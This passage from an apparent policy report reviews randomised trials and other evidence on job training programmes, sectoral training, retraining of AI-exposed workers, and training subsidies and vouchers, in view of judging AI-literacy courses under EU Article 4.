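Trials avoid the problem of selection, and three American ones were big enough to test national programmes. Each gives a different reason for caution.

The Job Training Partnership Act trial randomly assigned about 21,000 applicants, mostly on low incomes, in 16 areas. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) reported that women offered the programme earned about 10 per cent more over the next 30 months than women in the control group, and men about 5 per cent more, but that young people's earnings did not rise. The GAO found no significant effect after five years, which suggests that the adults' modest gains did not clearly last.

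Job Corps is a much more intensive programme. It takes disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, usually houses them at a training centre, and provides schooling, vocational training, health care and counselling. It serves about 60,000 people a year and costs about $1.5 billion, or about $25,000 per person. For more than a year from late 1994, the research firm Mathematica randomly assigned nearly all eligible applicants nationwide to a group that could enrol or a control group that could not. About 73 per cent of those offered a place enrolled, and they stayed for eight months on average. Participants received about 1,000 more hours of teaching than they otherwise would have, roughly an extra year of school.

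Job Corps gives participants the time and intensity that training may need to work, and its early results were good. It raised the chance of getting a high-school equivalency certificate by over 20 percentage points, and the chance of getting a vocational certificate by about as much. Arrests and convictions fell by about 15 per cent. Earnings rose in the third and fourth years after assignment, once people had left the programme. But *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008), which followed participants through nine years of tax records, found that the earnings gains lasted only for the oldest.

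*National Job Corps Study* (Schochet, 2018) extended the tax records to 2015, when the participants were between 36 and 44. That year, 64.1 per cent of those offered a place had a job with an employer, against 64.0 per cent of the control group. Between 2001 and 2015, those offered a place earned an average of $207,708 from such jobs, only $286 more than the control group. Both groups' yearly earnings rose from about $12,000 to $16,500, but the control group had caught up with the trainees.

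Results were better for people who applied between the ages of 20 and 24. In 2015, participants in this group were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have a job than they would have been without the programme, and earned $1,265 more. They were also about 40 per cent less likely to receive disability benefits. The employment effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the earnings effect was not significant even at that level. Schochet notes that the group was too small for a reliable test. The trial could have detected a difference in earnings between the treatment and control groups only if it was about $1,980 or more, over twice the difference he found.

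*Long‐Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program* (Schochet, 2021), the journal version of the study, presents the results for the older group as evidence that a national programme for disadvantaged young people can have lasting benefits. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews evaluations of social programmes, objected that the article's abstract reports the findings selectively and that the trial does not demonstrate long-term gains.

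The critics are right about Job Corps as a whole. The older group's advantage is plausible, since it appeared in the earlier records too, but those records came from the same people and the same lottery. If the lottery happened to put slightly more employable 22-year-olds in the programme group, the advantage would show up in every later year. Participants who applied at 18 or 19 were 4.6 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2013 and 2014, and that result was statistically stronger than the older group's gain. Few people would argue that Job Corps harms 18-year-olds in the long run, so the gain for 20-year-olds deserves similar caution.

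The third trial separated training from the help that usually comes with it. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 funded services for job seekers at local centres across the United States. Anyone could use the basic services, such as job listings. Some people also received "intensive" services, chiefly one-to-one help from staff, and some received money for training. For Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, researchers randomly selected local areas, 28 of which took part, and enrolled more than 35,000 people between late 2011 and early 2013. A lottery decided whether each person could receive all three kinds of service, only basic and intensive services, or only basic services. These restrictions lasted 15 months.

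*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016) found that help from staff had raised earnings by about $600 a quarter, or 17 per cent, within 15 months. Offering funded training on top of that help had not raised earnings further by the end of the 30-month follow-up.

This does not prove that the courses were useless. As in the Job Training Partnership Act trial, some people never took up the training and others found it elsewhere, which shrinks the measured difference. The thirty months also include time spent in class. Still, based on the meta-analysis, at least part of the gain should have appeared by then. The result also matters for judging courses that combine teaching with personal advice, because the advice may produce most of the effect.

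### Could the gains come even later?

One study gives some support to the view that even 20 years of follow-up can be too short. Aizer, Early and colleagues studied the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men work and training between 1933 and 1942. They linked enrolment records to census, Social Security and death records, and found that men who spent more time in the programme lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes, even though their employment and wages were no better in the short run.

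Length of service in the Civilian Conservation Corps was not randomly assigned. The researchers tried to correct for this, partly by using the Job Corps trial's short-term results to estimate how much selection biased their comparison. They also compared men who stayed longer with men who left sooner, so the study does not measure the effect of joining. The benefits included greater height and better health, which for men who enrolled during the Depression may owe as much to regular meals as to anything they learned.

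The long-run evidence on training itself is less encouraging. Besides Job Corps, Schochet cites a 1992 study of young participants in the National Supported Work programme, which LaLonde used for his test. It found no effect on their earnings after eight years. So a government that funds a course can reasonably wait a year or two before judging it, but should not assume that a course with no visible effect by then will have one later, or that an early gain will last.

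### Trials in poorer countries

Card and colleagues' estimates come mostly from rich countries with unemployment insurance. Governments in poorer countries have mainly used vocational training, often for young people who volunteer for it.

*How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (McKenzie, 2017) reviewed randomised trials and concluded that active labour market programmes achieve much less than policymakers assume. Many trials found no significant effect on employment or earnings. On average, vocational training raised employment by about 2 percentage points, or about two more people in work for every 100 places. Even if each place cost only $1,000, that would be about $50,000 per extra person employed.

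McKenzie's explanation is that city labour markets in these countries often work better than governments think. If employers and workers are already finding each other, a course has no major obstacle to remove. In *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (2024), Carranza and McKenzie again found modest average effects for standard programmes, although some newer designs did better.

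The average for these trials is close to the first-year average in Card and colleagues' meta-analysis and well below its averages for later years. The kinds of jobs available and how long researchers followed the trainees, among other things, could explain the difference. But the trials in poorer countries also fit a pattern in the meta-analysis, where studies that use lotteries tend to find smaller long-run effects than studies that use other methods.

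### When a trainee takes someone else's job

Even a perfect trial can overstate how much a programme raises a country's employment. Suppose a trial has 100 trainees and 100 people in a comparison group, and 50 people in each group would have found work without the programme. The course makes the trainees more attractive to employers, who hire four of them for jobs that four people in the comparison group would otherwise have got. Now 54 trainees and 46 people in the comparison group have work. The measured effect is 8 percentage points, but the total number of people in work is still 100.

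Economists call this displacement. Almost none of the studies in the meta-analysis measure it, because they compare participants only with non-participants. Measuring it also requires data on what happens to job seekers in places where nobody gets the programme.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in France on intensive job-placement help for educated young people who had been unemployed for some time. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets to offer the help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its eligible job seekers. A second lottery chose the individuals within each area. They could then compare people who lost the second lottery with similar people in areas where nobody received an offer. If the programme only moved jobs from one job seeker to another, those who lost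 the lottery would do worse.

After eight months, people who received the offer were more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who had not. But the gain didn't last, and part of it seemed to come at the expense of those without an offer. This displacement was worst where jobs were scarce and where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

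Job-search help mostly helps people get jobs ahead of other applicants. Training can do better if it prepares people for vacancies that employers cannot otherwise fill, as sectoral programmes (courses designed with employers in one industry) try to do. Without such a shortage, a newly trained bookkeeper may take a job that another bookkeeper would have had.

The French results also cast doubt on the finding that programmes work best when the economy is weak. Vacancies are scarcest then, so large measured gains for trainees may partly be losses for the people they compete with. An evaluation of an AI course would have the same problem if it counted new jobs or promotions, but not if it counted the errors people catch, because a caseworker who learns to spot a wrong income limit doesn't stop her colleagues from spotting others.

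## Which training programmes have large and lasting effects?

Sectoral programmes, which are designed with employers in one industry, provide the best evidence that training can raise earnings substantially and for years. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised trials in the United States, covering eight programmes and 6,465 people. In the year after training ended, people offered a place earned 14 to 38 per cent more than the control groups. These figures include people who were offered a place but didn't attend, so the effect on those who attended was probably larger.

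Researchers followed participants for at least five years in three of the trials, which tested WorkAdvance, Project QUEST and Year Up. Most of the gain remained at the end of the follow-up.

### Who got in and what they learned

The research organisation MDRC tested the same model, WorkAdvance, at four community organisations that enrolled people between June 2011 and June 2013. Applicants had to show maths and reading skills between the sixth and tenth grades of American school (roughly ages 11 to 16), depending on the provider, and meet other conditions such as passing a drug test. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably put off less motivated people.

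Those who got in attended 5 to 12 sessions, usually a full day each, on applying for jobs and behaving professionally. They then trained for a particular occupation. Per Scholas, a New York provider that requires a high school diploma or its equivalent, gave 15 weeks of IT training. Training at the other sites lasted 2 to 32 weeks. Staff then helped people find jobs in the industry and tried to stay in touch with the worker and the employer.

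Project QUEST, which two community organisations in San Antonio founded in 1992, takes much longer. It helps low-income adults, most of them Hispanic women, take full-time courses at local community colleges, chiefly in health care. The courses last one to three years and lead to a certificate or a two-year degree, for example in nursing. People who need to improve their reading or maths take longest. According to Social Programs That Work (2024), a website that reviews trials of social programmes, people receive help for 23 months on average, which costs about $14,400 per person.

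Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are not doing well in education or work. They spend six months in class, learning IT or business skills and how to behave in an office, then six months as interns, often at large companies. The evaluators randomly assigned 2,544 young people to the programme or a control group. AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, puts the cost at $28,290 per participant, of which employers covered 59 per cent by paying for their interns.

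### Earnings year by year

This table shows how much more the people who were offered a place earned than the control group. Years count from the lottery, so they include time spent in training.

| Programme | During training | First years afterwards | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, all four sites | Lower for two quarters | 14% more in year 2, 12% in year 3 | 12% more in about year 6 |
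| Year Up | Somewhat lower | 39% more in year 2, 41% in year 3 | 34% more in year 5, 28% in year 7 |
| Project QUEST | Somewhat lower in years 1 and 2 | Slightly more in year 3, 21% in year 6 | 18% more in year 9, 15% in year 11 |

All three programmes show the lock-in effect. Project QUEST would have looked like a failure after two years, because most of its participants were still at college. Governments should therefore wait a year or two after a course ends before judging it.

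The earnings gains from Year Up and Project QUEST have shrunk, but slowly. *Benefits That Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022) gives Year Up's gain as $1,895 a quarter in year 7. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* gives Project QUEST's gain as $5,726 in year 9 and $4,616 in year 11. The year 11 gain was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is unsurprising in a trial of a few hundred people.

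Project QUEST's evaluators published a fourteen-year follow-up in 2024. One of them, Mark Elliott, told the San Antonio Report that the programme's earnings gains were the longest-lasting anyone had found for an American training programme. He said only five or six organisations in the country had ever shown significant earnings gains in an evaluation this rigorous.

The programmes' benefits also seem to exceed their costs. Fein and Dastrup estimate that after seven years Year Up had returned $2.46 to society for every dollar spent, up from $1.66 after five. Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services the control group used, and raised earnings by a total of $28,661 over five years.

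Job Corps costs about as much as Year Up and takes people of similar ages, but unlike Year Up it had almost no long-run effect on earnings. Spending $25,000 or more on a young person is evidently not enough to produce a lasting gain. Year Up is much more selective and places its trainees in companies that might hire them.

### Why the gains lasted

Most of the extra earnings came from better-paid jobs. In years 2 and 3, people offered a place in WorkAdvance earned 13 per cent more than the control group but worked in only 5 per cent more quarters. By years 5 and 6, the effect on employment had disappeared but the effect on earnings remained. Year Up's earnings gains also came mostly from better-paid jobs. Eighteen months after the lottery, 46 per cent of those offered a place had a job paying at least $15 an hour, against 15 per cent of the control group.

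They got these jobs by moving into the industry they had trained for. Two years after the lottery, 45 per cent of the WorkAdvance group had their current or latest job in the target sector, compared with 21 per cent of the control group. If WorkAdvance had raised earnings only by moving people into the sector, each person it moved would have had to gain about $10,500 a year. Control-group members who worked in the sector earned only about $5,000 more than those who did not. WorkAdvance therefore probably also got people into better firms within the sector, or raised the pay of some who would have worked there anyway. Errors in how people described their jobs could account for part of the gap between the $10,500 and $5,000 figures.

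Katz and colleagues suggest that employers don't train these workers themselves because of poaching. A company that pays to train a network technician may lose her to a competitor that paid nothing, so companies spend too little on skills that are useful elsewhere. Most low-wage workers can't afford the training either. Sectoral programmes provide it, and a certificate that the whole industry recognises lets workers take their skills to other employers. Per Scholas raised the share of people with a relevant credential from 8 to 54 per cent.

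A less optimistic explanation is that a programme gets people into an industry during a temporary shortage, and their advantage disappears once others have trained for the same jobs. The gains at Year Up and Project QUEST have lasted too long for this to explain them fully, though a shortage of nurses can last more than ten years.

The gains might also owe little to the training. Perhaps people mainly needed someone to vouch for them, prepare them for interviews and help when a car broke down or childcare fell through. Two WorkAdvance sites, Madison Strategies in Tulsa and Towards Employment in Ohio, at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them. Staff thought the results were poor and largely stopped doing this, and the estimated gains at both sites then rose. But the sites had not chosen at random who trained first, the estimates were imprecise, and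 the providers were also gaining experience. The evidence tentatively suggests that training is a necessary part of the package, but does not show that it would work alone.

Katz and colleagues emphasise credentials, and a trial they cite from Uganda supports this. In the trial, vocational training that led to a certificate in a transferable skill gave young people longer-lasting gains than equally long training inside a single firm.

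The trials can't rule out displacement, since people who lost the lottery may have competed with trainees for the same jobs. Katz and colleagues expect less displacement than in the French job-search experiment, because the programmes train people for occupations where employers are short of staff. They also argue that anyone who loses out on a good IT job probably has other good options. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying the number of training places between cities, as the French researchers did.

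### Sites and copies that failed

The WorkAdvance average hides a wide range. This table shows average yearly earnings in years 2 and 3.

| Provider | Industry | Control group's earnings | Gain from the offer | Increase in share working in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | IT | $15,769 | $4,877 (31%) | 42 points |
| Towards Employment | Health care, manufacturing | $12,309 | $1,532 (12%) | 18 points |
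| Madison Strategies | Transport, manufacturing | $15,167 | $870 (6%) | 23 points |
| St. Nick's Alliance | Environmental clean-up, pest control | $15,659 | −$90 (−1%) | 11 points |

Only the Per Scholas gain was statistically significant. Per Scholas was also the only one of the four providers that had a mature sectoral programme before the trial, and an earlier version of its course had raised earnings by 35 per cent in a separate trial.

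St. Nick's Alliance, also in New York, did move people into its chosen industry. But workers in that industry earned about the same as those who found jobs elsewhere, so moving did not raise their earnings. In national data, pest control workers averaged about $27,000 a year, compared with about $63,000 for network administrators, an occupation Per Scholas trained people for.

Later attempts at the sectoral approach had mixed results. A programme for manufacturing workers in Illinois raised earnings by 28 per cent in the second year. Three health care programmes, including one in San Diego and one in Seattle, produced no detectable earnings gain within three years. People offered a place in these three got little more training than the control group, who had found courses elsewhere. The programmes also seem to have trained people for worse-paid jobs than Project QUEST did. A fourth health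 care programme, at a community college in Arizona, greatly increased the number of people with qualifications but had not raised earnings by the third year. Its courses were long, so earnings may still rise later, as they did in Project QUEST.

MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* also concludes that sectoral programmes can raise earnings in the long term, but that not all of them do. MDRC thinks future work should focus on making the approach more consistent.

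### What screening means for everyone else

The trials show that these programmes do more than pick people who would have succeeded anyway. The lottery took place after the screening, so the control group had passed the same tests and was just as motivated. If the participants' talent explained their success, the control group would have done equally well.

The objection is much stronger when applied to expanding a programme. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants pass the screening and gain 30 per cent from the course. If a government admits all 100 and the other 70 gain nothing, the average gain falls to 9 per cent while the cost per person stays the same. The other 70 might gain just as much, but we can't know from these trials because they included only people who had passed.

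Screening may also be part of how the programmes work. An employer who has had good experiences with Per Scholas graduates may interview the next one despite the missing university degree. If so, a programme that stopped screening would lose some of its value even for its strongest participants, because employers would trust its recommendation less. Katz and colleagues suggest that people who can't yet pass the tests could first go through a youth programme or a subsidised job.

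### Do workers in AI-exposed jobs gain from retraining?

Two recent studies examine how well American public training helps workers whose jobs are threatened by technology, and their findings seem to conflict. Both use records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), which replaced the 1998 act whose services Mathematica had tested with a lottery. Neither study evaluates courses in using or checking AI.

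*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) measured the extent to which AI could do the tasks in each occupation. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most exposed, and manual workers such as movers and packers were among the least. The study then matched each trainee with a similar person who had lost a similar job in the same period and received only job-search help.

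In the August 2025 version, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with, a gain roughly 25 per cent smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than the average for highly exposed workers. The data started with 1.6 million spells of training, but most records lacked an occupation code, so the estimates used only 108,215 trainees. They covered only three quarters after the programme.

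The revised version uses 1.9 million spells from 2012 to 2024. Hyman and colleagues now estimate that highly exposed workers gained about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 a quarter in 2022–2024. Workers from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout.

The explanation has changed as well. In August 2025 Hyman and colleagues thought the recent gains were large because employers were short of staff and more willing to hire someone with a new certificate. They now attribute the gains mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. The earlier version had already suggested that people benefited from avoiding AI-exposed work. Still, hiring was unusually strong for part of 2022–2024, so some of the gain may disappear when jobs are scarcer.

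Jacobs, of Google DeepMind, and Canedy (2026) give a much gloomier picture in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* They analysed over 23 million WIOA records and scored each participant from −1 to 1. Half the score depended on the change in the person's wage, and half on whether the new job involved fewer routine mental or manual tasks. The median score was 0.01, where zero meant no change. About 45 per cent of participants returned to their previous industry, and 27 per cent to their previous occupation.

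Wages rose for most people, including over three quarters of those who received formal training. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of this was mean reversion, meaning that wages would have recovered from an unusually bad period even without a course. Before they enrolled, trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants, another example of Ashenfelter's dip, so they had more room to recover.

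Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers studied. Only about 5 per cent of the people in the DeepMind study received any training. Most of the others got job matching or career advice, as did the comparison group in Hyman and colleagues' study. The DeepMind result is therefore mainly about job-search help, which unsurprisingly rarely moves people into a different kind of work.

The studies also measure different things. Jacobs and Canedy chose routine tasks because computers were automating them in the years they studied, and they acknowledge that a person can move into less routine work and become more exposed to AI. Conversely, a call-centre worker who retrains as a lorry driver becomes less exposed to AI, but her new work may be just as routine. Lorry driving was the most common occupation after training in the DeepMind data.

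Among trainees, 39 per cent moved into jobs with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 per cent into jobs with fewer routine manual ones, compared with 22 per cent of people without training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase, which understates the first figure. But people chose whether to train, and the researchers could calculate the full score for only about 1 per cent of records. Those records may come from places with better-run programmes than most.

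Hyman and colleagues have the better design for estimating how much training adds to pay, because a matched comparison group should remove much of the mean reversion. Trainees and their matches had also earned similar amounts before the programme, although the researchers had not matched them on earnings. But one of LaLonde's comparison groups passed a similar check and still gave the wrong answer. Caseworkers help to decide who gets training. Hyman and colleagues think this adds some randomness, but caseworkers might equally favour the applicants they expect to do well.

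Mathematica's trial also gives reason to doubt the size of the gains, because offering people funded training did not raise their earnings. The trial was earlier and some people never took up the offer, which could explain part of the gap with Hyman and colleagues' estimates, but selection could explain part of it too. Training probably helped some AI-exposed workers move into better-paid jobs in the early 2020s, and probably raised their earnings by less than $2,900 a quarter.

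The effects also depend on who is trained. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that the trainees were mostly displaced workers on lower incomes, and that she would not advise everyone to take a job-training course based on these results. The trainees' situation was very different from that of an accountant whose firm has just bought an AI tool.

The DeepMind study fits the evidence on sectoral programmes in one respect. In its data, 71 per cent of people in registered apprenticeships had a positive score, against 58 per cent of those without training. Apprentices learn a trade while working for an employer who already wants them. But they have to persuade an employer to take them on, so selection probably explains part of their advantage.

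### Do AI courses share these features?

The successful sectoral programmes combine several features, and no trial has varied them one at a time, so nobody knows which ones a shorter course could safely leave out.

Employers acting under Article 4 know what their staff do and which AI systems they use, which gives them an advantage over outside providers. A benefits office, for example, could build a course around its own letters and past mistakes. But it would be training people for the jobs they already have, whereas the sectoral programmes raised earnings mainly by moving people into new ones.

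| Feature | Strongest sectoral programmes | Measures under Article 4 | Free online AI courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Tests of basic skills, interviews | Usually none, though the employer has already chosen its staff | None |
| Length | Mostly from 15 weeks to three years, though courses at one successful Milwaukee programme took 2 to 8 weeks | Up to the employer, with no legal minimum | From twenty minutes to about thirty hours |
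| Specific job | Yes, in an industry that pays better | Sometimes, for the person's current job | Rarely |
| Recognised credential | Yes, usually an industry certificate or degree | Not required | Often a badge or certificate, of uncertain value to employers |
| Personal support | Coaching and help with finding a job | Not required | Little or none |
| Link to employers | Close, often including internships or job placement | Built in, since the employer arranges the training | Usually weak |

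## What happens when the state pays for courses that people or firms choose?

A subsidy for AI courses adds to people's skills only if they would otherwise have bought less training. Economic theory gives some reasons to expect this, and evaluations of past subsidies show how often it happened.

### Who gains from training, and who pays

The worry about poaching that Katz and colleagues raise goes back at least to 1912, when the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that poaching gives firms too little reason to train their workers. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, showed that workers might get enough training anyway. He distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive in many firms, from specific training, which makes her more productive only in the firm that provides it.

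Suppose a firm spends €1,000 on a course that makes a bookkeeper worth €100 a month more to any employer. In a competitive labour market, other firms will offer her €100 a month more. Her employer has to match them, so it never gets its €1,000 back and has no reason to pay. But the bookkeeper keeps the whole gain, so she has good reason to pay for the course herself, for example by accepting a lower wage while she learns. Becker writes that wage as

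W₀ = MP′₀ − C

where MP′₀ is what she could have produced without the training and C is its cost, including the output lost while she learns. If she could have produced €3,000 in a month and the training costs €1,000 in all, she earns €2,000 that month.

Specific training is different because other employers won't pay more for a skill they can't use. The firm can recover its costs, so it will share them with the worker.

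If Becker is right, workers get too little general training only when they can't afford it, and better loans may help more than subsidies. But Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, point out that firms often do pay for general training. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and take an external exam, so their skills are useful to other employers. In 1991 the average German firm spent about DM 18,000 a year more on each apprentice than the apprentice produced. Even on very conservative assumptions, firms with more than 500 employees lost about DM 7,500 a year on each apprentice.

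In *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, the same two economists attribute this to frictions in the labour market. If changing jobs is slow and costly, the bookkeeper's pay may rise by only €60 a month when her productivity rises by €100. Her employer keeps the other €40 and recovers its €1,000 in just over two years. Firms will therefore pay for some general training, but probably too little, because they receive only part of the gain.

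### When someone else bears the cost of a mistake

These theories mainly explain how workers and employers share the gains from training, but much of the gain from oversight competence may go to other people.

Suppose the benefits office that uses AI to draft its letters can buy a course that costs €300 per caseworker, including her time, and leads her to catch ten more wrong letters. Each of those letters would have cost a claimant €100 and the office €10 to correct. The office saves €100, so the course isn't worth buying if the office considers only its own budget. Counting the claimants' losses, the course is worth €1,100. The caseworker also has little reason to pay for it, since the savings go to the office and the claimants.

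This is a better argument for a subsidy than the risk that trained staff will leave. It is weaker for a course that teaches people to draft emails faster, because the worker and the firm get most of the benefit and can reasonably pay for it. It is also weaker where claimants can sue or complain, because the office then bears more of the consequences of its errors, at least those that someone notices.

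In this example, a subsidy of more than €200 would lead the office to buy the course, but it would not change what the office gains when the caseworker spends an extra minute on a letter. An office that underinvests in training because it doesn't bear the consequences of errors will probably also give its staff too little time to check for them.

### Training that would have happened anyway

Deadweight is public money spent on training that would have happened anyway. England tested a generous subsidy in the Employer Training Pilots, which began in six areas in September 2002 and covered about a third of the English workforce two years later. Employers got free or subsidised courses for staff who lacked basic school-leaving qualifications. They had to give those staff 35 or 70 hours off to study, and in most areas the government compensated employers for the wages.

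For *Incentivising employers to train low-skilled workers* (2006), Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues surveyed employers and workers in pilot areas and in two similar areas without the scheme, and compared how training changed in each. They estimated that about 8 per cent of eligible employers would have provided such training without the pilots, which raised this share by less than one percentage point. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the training in the scheme was additional, so the government was mostly paying for training that employers would have provided anyway.

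These were early results, and the estimated increase was not clearly different from zero. The final version of the study, *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (2011), still found no significant effect on take-up of training in the first three years.

By then the government had launched a national version, Train to Gain, in April 2006. In its first three years it cost £1.47 billion and 1.25 million people started training. According to the National Audit Office's *Train to Gain* (2009), half of the employers who used it said they would have arranged the same or similar training without it. The auditors concluded that the programme had not been good value for money over its lifetime. The responsible department disagreed, citing high satisfaction and the 71 per cent of learners who achieved their courses' aims, but neither measure shows what would have happened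 without the programme.

The auditors' estimate of deadweight, at half, is much lower than the 85 to 90 per cent in the pilots. Train to Gain made a greater effort to reach employers who did little training, which may have reduced deadweight. But the methods also differed. The pilot study compared areas, whereas the auditors relied on employers' accounts of what they would have done without the subsidy, and an employer who has received free training has some reason to say that the subsidy mattered.

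The National Audit Office also advised the department to reconsider paying for qualifications that the law already required. Paying for required training is a particular problem in the EU, where Article 4 already requires employers to take measures on AI literacy. If a firm would have bought a short course anyway to comply, subsidising that course adds no training. A subsidy is more likely to add training if it pays only for training beyond what a cautious firm would buy, such as practice in finding errors in the firm's own AI system.

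Newer American evidence is more favourable to employer subsidies. *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) studies grants that 18 US states gave firms to train their own workers. The median grant was $1,000 per trainee, and firms typically had to pay half the training cost. Grants were more common where firms competed harder for workers, as one would expect if fear of poaching discourages training. Firms that received a grant grew faster than similar firms without one for years afterwards.

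Dillon and colleagues conclude that the grants did not simply replace private spending. The growth is consistent with that conclusion, but firms chose to apply, and a firm that plans to expand has more reason to seek money for training. The researchers matched firms on past size and hiring, which does not account for their plans. Unlike Abramovsky and colleagues, they also did not estimate how much training the firms would have done without a grant.

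### What voucher lotteries found

Vouchers let workers choose their own courses. The Swiss government tested them in January 2006 by sending them to 2,437 adults aged 20 to 60, chosen at random from participants in the national labour force survey. The vouchers were worth 200, 750 or 1,500 Swiss francs and were valid for any adult education course that started by July. Nobody told the recipients that they were in an experiment. The control group was 17,234 other people in the survey.

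Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market*, report that 18.4 per cent of recipients redeemed their voucher. Most of them chose courses related to their job, foreign languages or IT, and the courses lasted 42 hours on average. The vouchers raised the share of people taking a course at their own expense by about 11 to 12 percentage points. The smallest voucher raised participation by 10 points, and each of the larger ones raised it by 14.

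A year later, the vouchers had no detectable effect on earnings or employment. The experiment was large enough that an average rise of more than about 1 per cent in recipients' earnings is unlikely. But only about a tenth of recipients took a course because of the voucher, so even a 10 per cent rise in their earnings would have raised the average by just 1 per cent and could have gone undetected.

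Without the lottery, a comparison using the same data would have been misleading. People who had taken a course at their own expense earned 6.8 per cent more the next year than people of the same age, sex and nationality who had not. Adjusting for education, earlier pay and other characteristics cut the difference to 1.5 per cent. The lottery-based estimate was slightly below zero, though very imprecise.

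The vouchers may also have replaced some training that employers would have paid for. Schwerdt and colleagues found no significant sign of this in 2011, but the journal version of their paper, *The Impact of an Adult Education Voucher Program* (2012), concludes that the vouchers appeared to crowd out firm-financed training.

*The impact of training vouchers on low-skilled workers* (Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink, 2014) reports a Dutch experiment that gave larger vouchers, worth €1,000, to randomly chosen low-skilled workers, who usually get less training. Over two years, the vouchers raised participation in training by almost 20 percentage points, from 45 per cent. Deadweight, the share of subsidised training that would have happened anyway, was almost 60 per cent. The vouchers had no significant effect on monthly wages or on how often people changed jobs.

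At that rate of deadweight, the government pays for about five vouchers to get two additional people into training. If each person spends the full €1,000, every additional trainee costs about €2,500. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, reports a higher cost for one UK programme, which spent £500 to £1,000 per participant on incentives. Including careers advice, the programme cost £5,000 to £6,000 per extra trainee.

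The Dutch vouchers also led people to choose more general training, as Becker's theory predicts. A worker spending her own voucher has little reason to buy a skill that only her current employer can use. AI vouchers will therefore probably pay for introductions to popular chatbots rather than practice handling the errors of one office's system.

Vouchers elsewhere have not done much better. In Germany, Fitzenberger and his co-authors studied vouchers for unemployed people and found only small gains in employment and none in earnings four years after the award, although low-skilled people did benefit. *Training Vouchers and Labor Market Outcomes in Chile* (Kaplan, Novella and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a voucher for workers, the Bono Trabajador Activo, reduced employment and earnings overall but helped women. Neither study assigned vouchers by lottery, and the German one covers people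 without jobs, so the Swiss and Dutch experiments are better guides to what an AI voucher would do for people with jobs.

### Who takes up the offer

Subsidies open to everyone tend to reach people who already have more education. This table shows how the Swiss vouchers affected people with different qualifications.

| Highest qualification | Increase in share taking a self-financed course | Change in average earnings a year later |
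|---|---|---|
| Compulsory schooling | 7 points | −2.5% |
| Vocational training | 12 points | +1.5% |
| University entrance diploma | 15 points | +0.7% |
| Non-academic tertiary degree | 18 points | −2.7% |
| University degree | 15 points | −1.9% |

None of the changes in earnings is statistically significant. Schwerdt and colleagues nevertheless argue that less educated people would gain most from adult education. Their evidence is rather weak, because it relies on comparisons between people who chose to take courses and people who did not, and on a nearly significant result for people with vocational training. The pattern in take-up is much clearer, with people who had only compulsory schooling the least likely to respond.

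AI training in the United States starts from a similar position. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed a representative sample of Americans in November 2025 and published the results on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, in *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026). The survey found that 59 per cent of employed college graduates had used AI at work in the past year, compared with 23 per cent of workers without a degree. Some 38 per cent of workers said AI training was important to them, but only 16 per cent said their employer offered any.

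The survey also asked workers without access to such training what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that provided it. The average answer was 11.4 per cent, but 61 per cent of these workers would give up nothing. The question was hypothetical, and a worker may reasonably think that her employer should pay. Still, many people may ignore even a free course. Among workers who did not consider AI training important, the most common reason was that they did not expect to use AI in their jobs.

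Workers without a degree were willing to give up significantly more of their pay for AI training than graduates were, yet they were less likely to have an employer who offered it, so lack of interest does not explain all of the gap in access. A government that wants to reach these workers could fund training through their employers instead of relying on them to find courses online.

Another problem with free online courses is that most people who sign up do not finish. The education researchers Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in 2019 that about 3 per cent of all participants in Harvard's and MIT's online courses in 2017–18 completed their course, compared with 46 per cent of those who had paid for a certificate. Paying may strengthen people's commitment, but people who already intend to finish are also more likely to pay. More people will presumably finish a twenty-minute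 AI lesson, because most of these courses were much longer, but a short lesson has less time to teach.

### Paying providers without checking them

A subsidy also creates an opportunity for fraud. Individual Learning Accounts opened across England in September 2000 and paid up to 80 per cent of the fee for basic courses in computing and maths. To attract new providers, the government let them register without checking the quality of their teaching. Some providers claimed money for training that never took place, and ministers closed the scheme in November 2001, after more than 2.5 million people had opened accounts. Officials later estimated that fraud and abuse might have cost £97 million.

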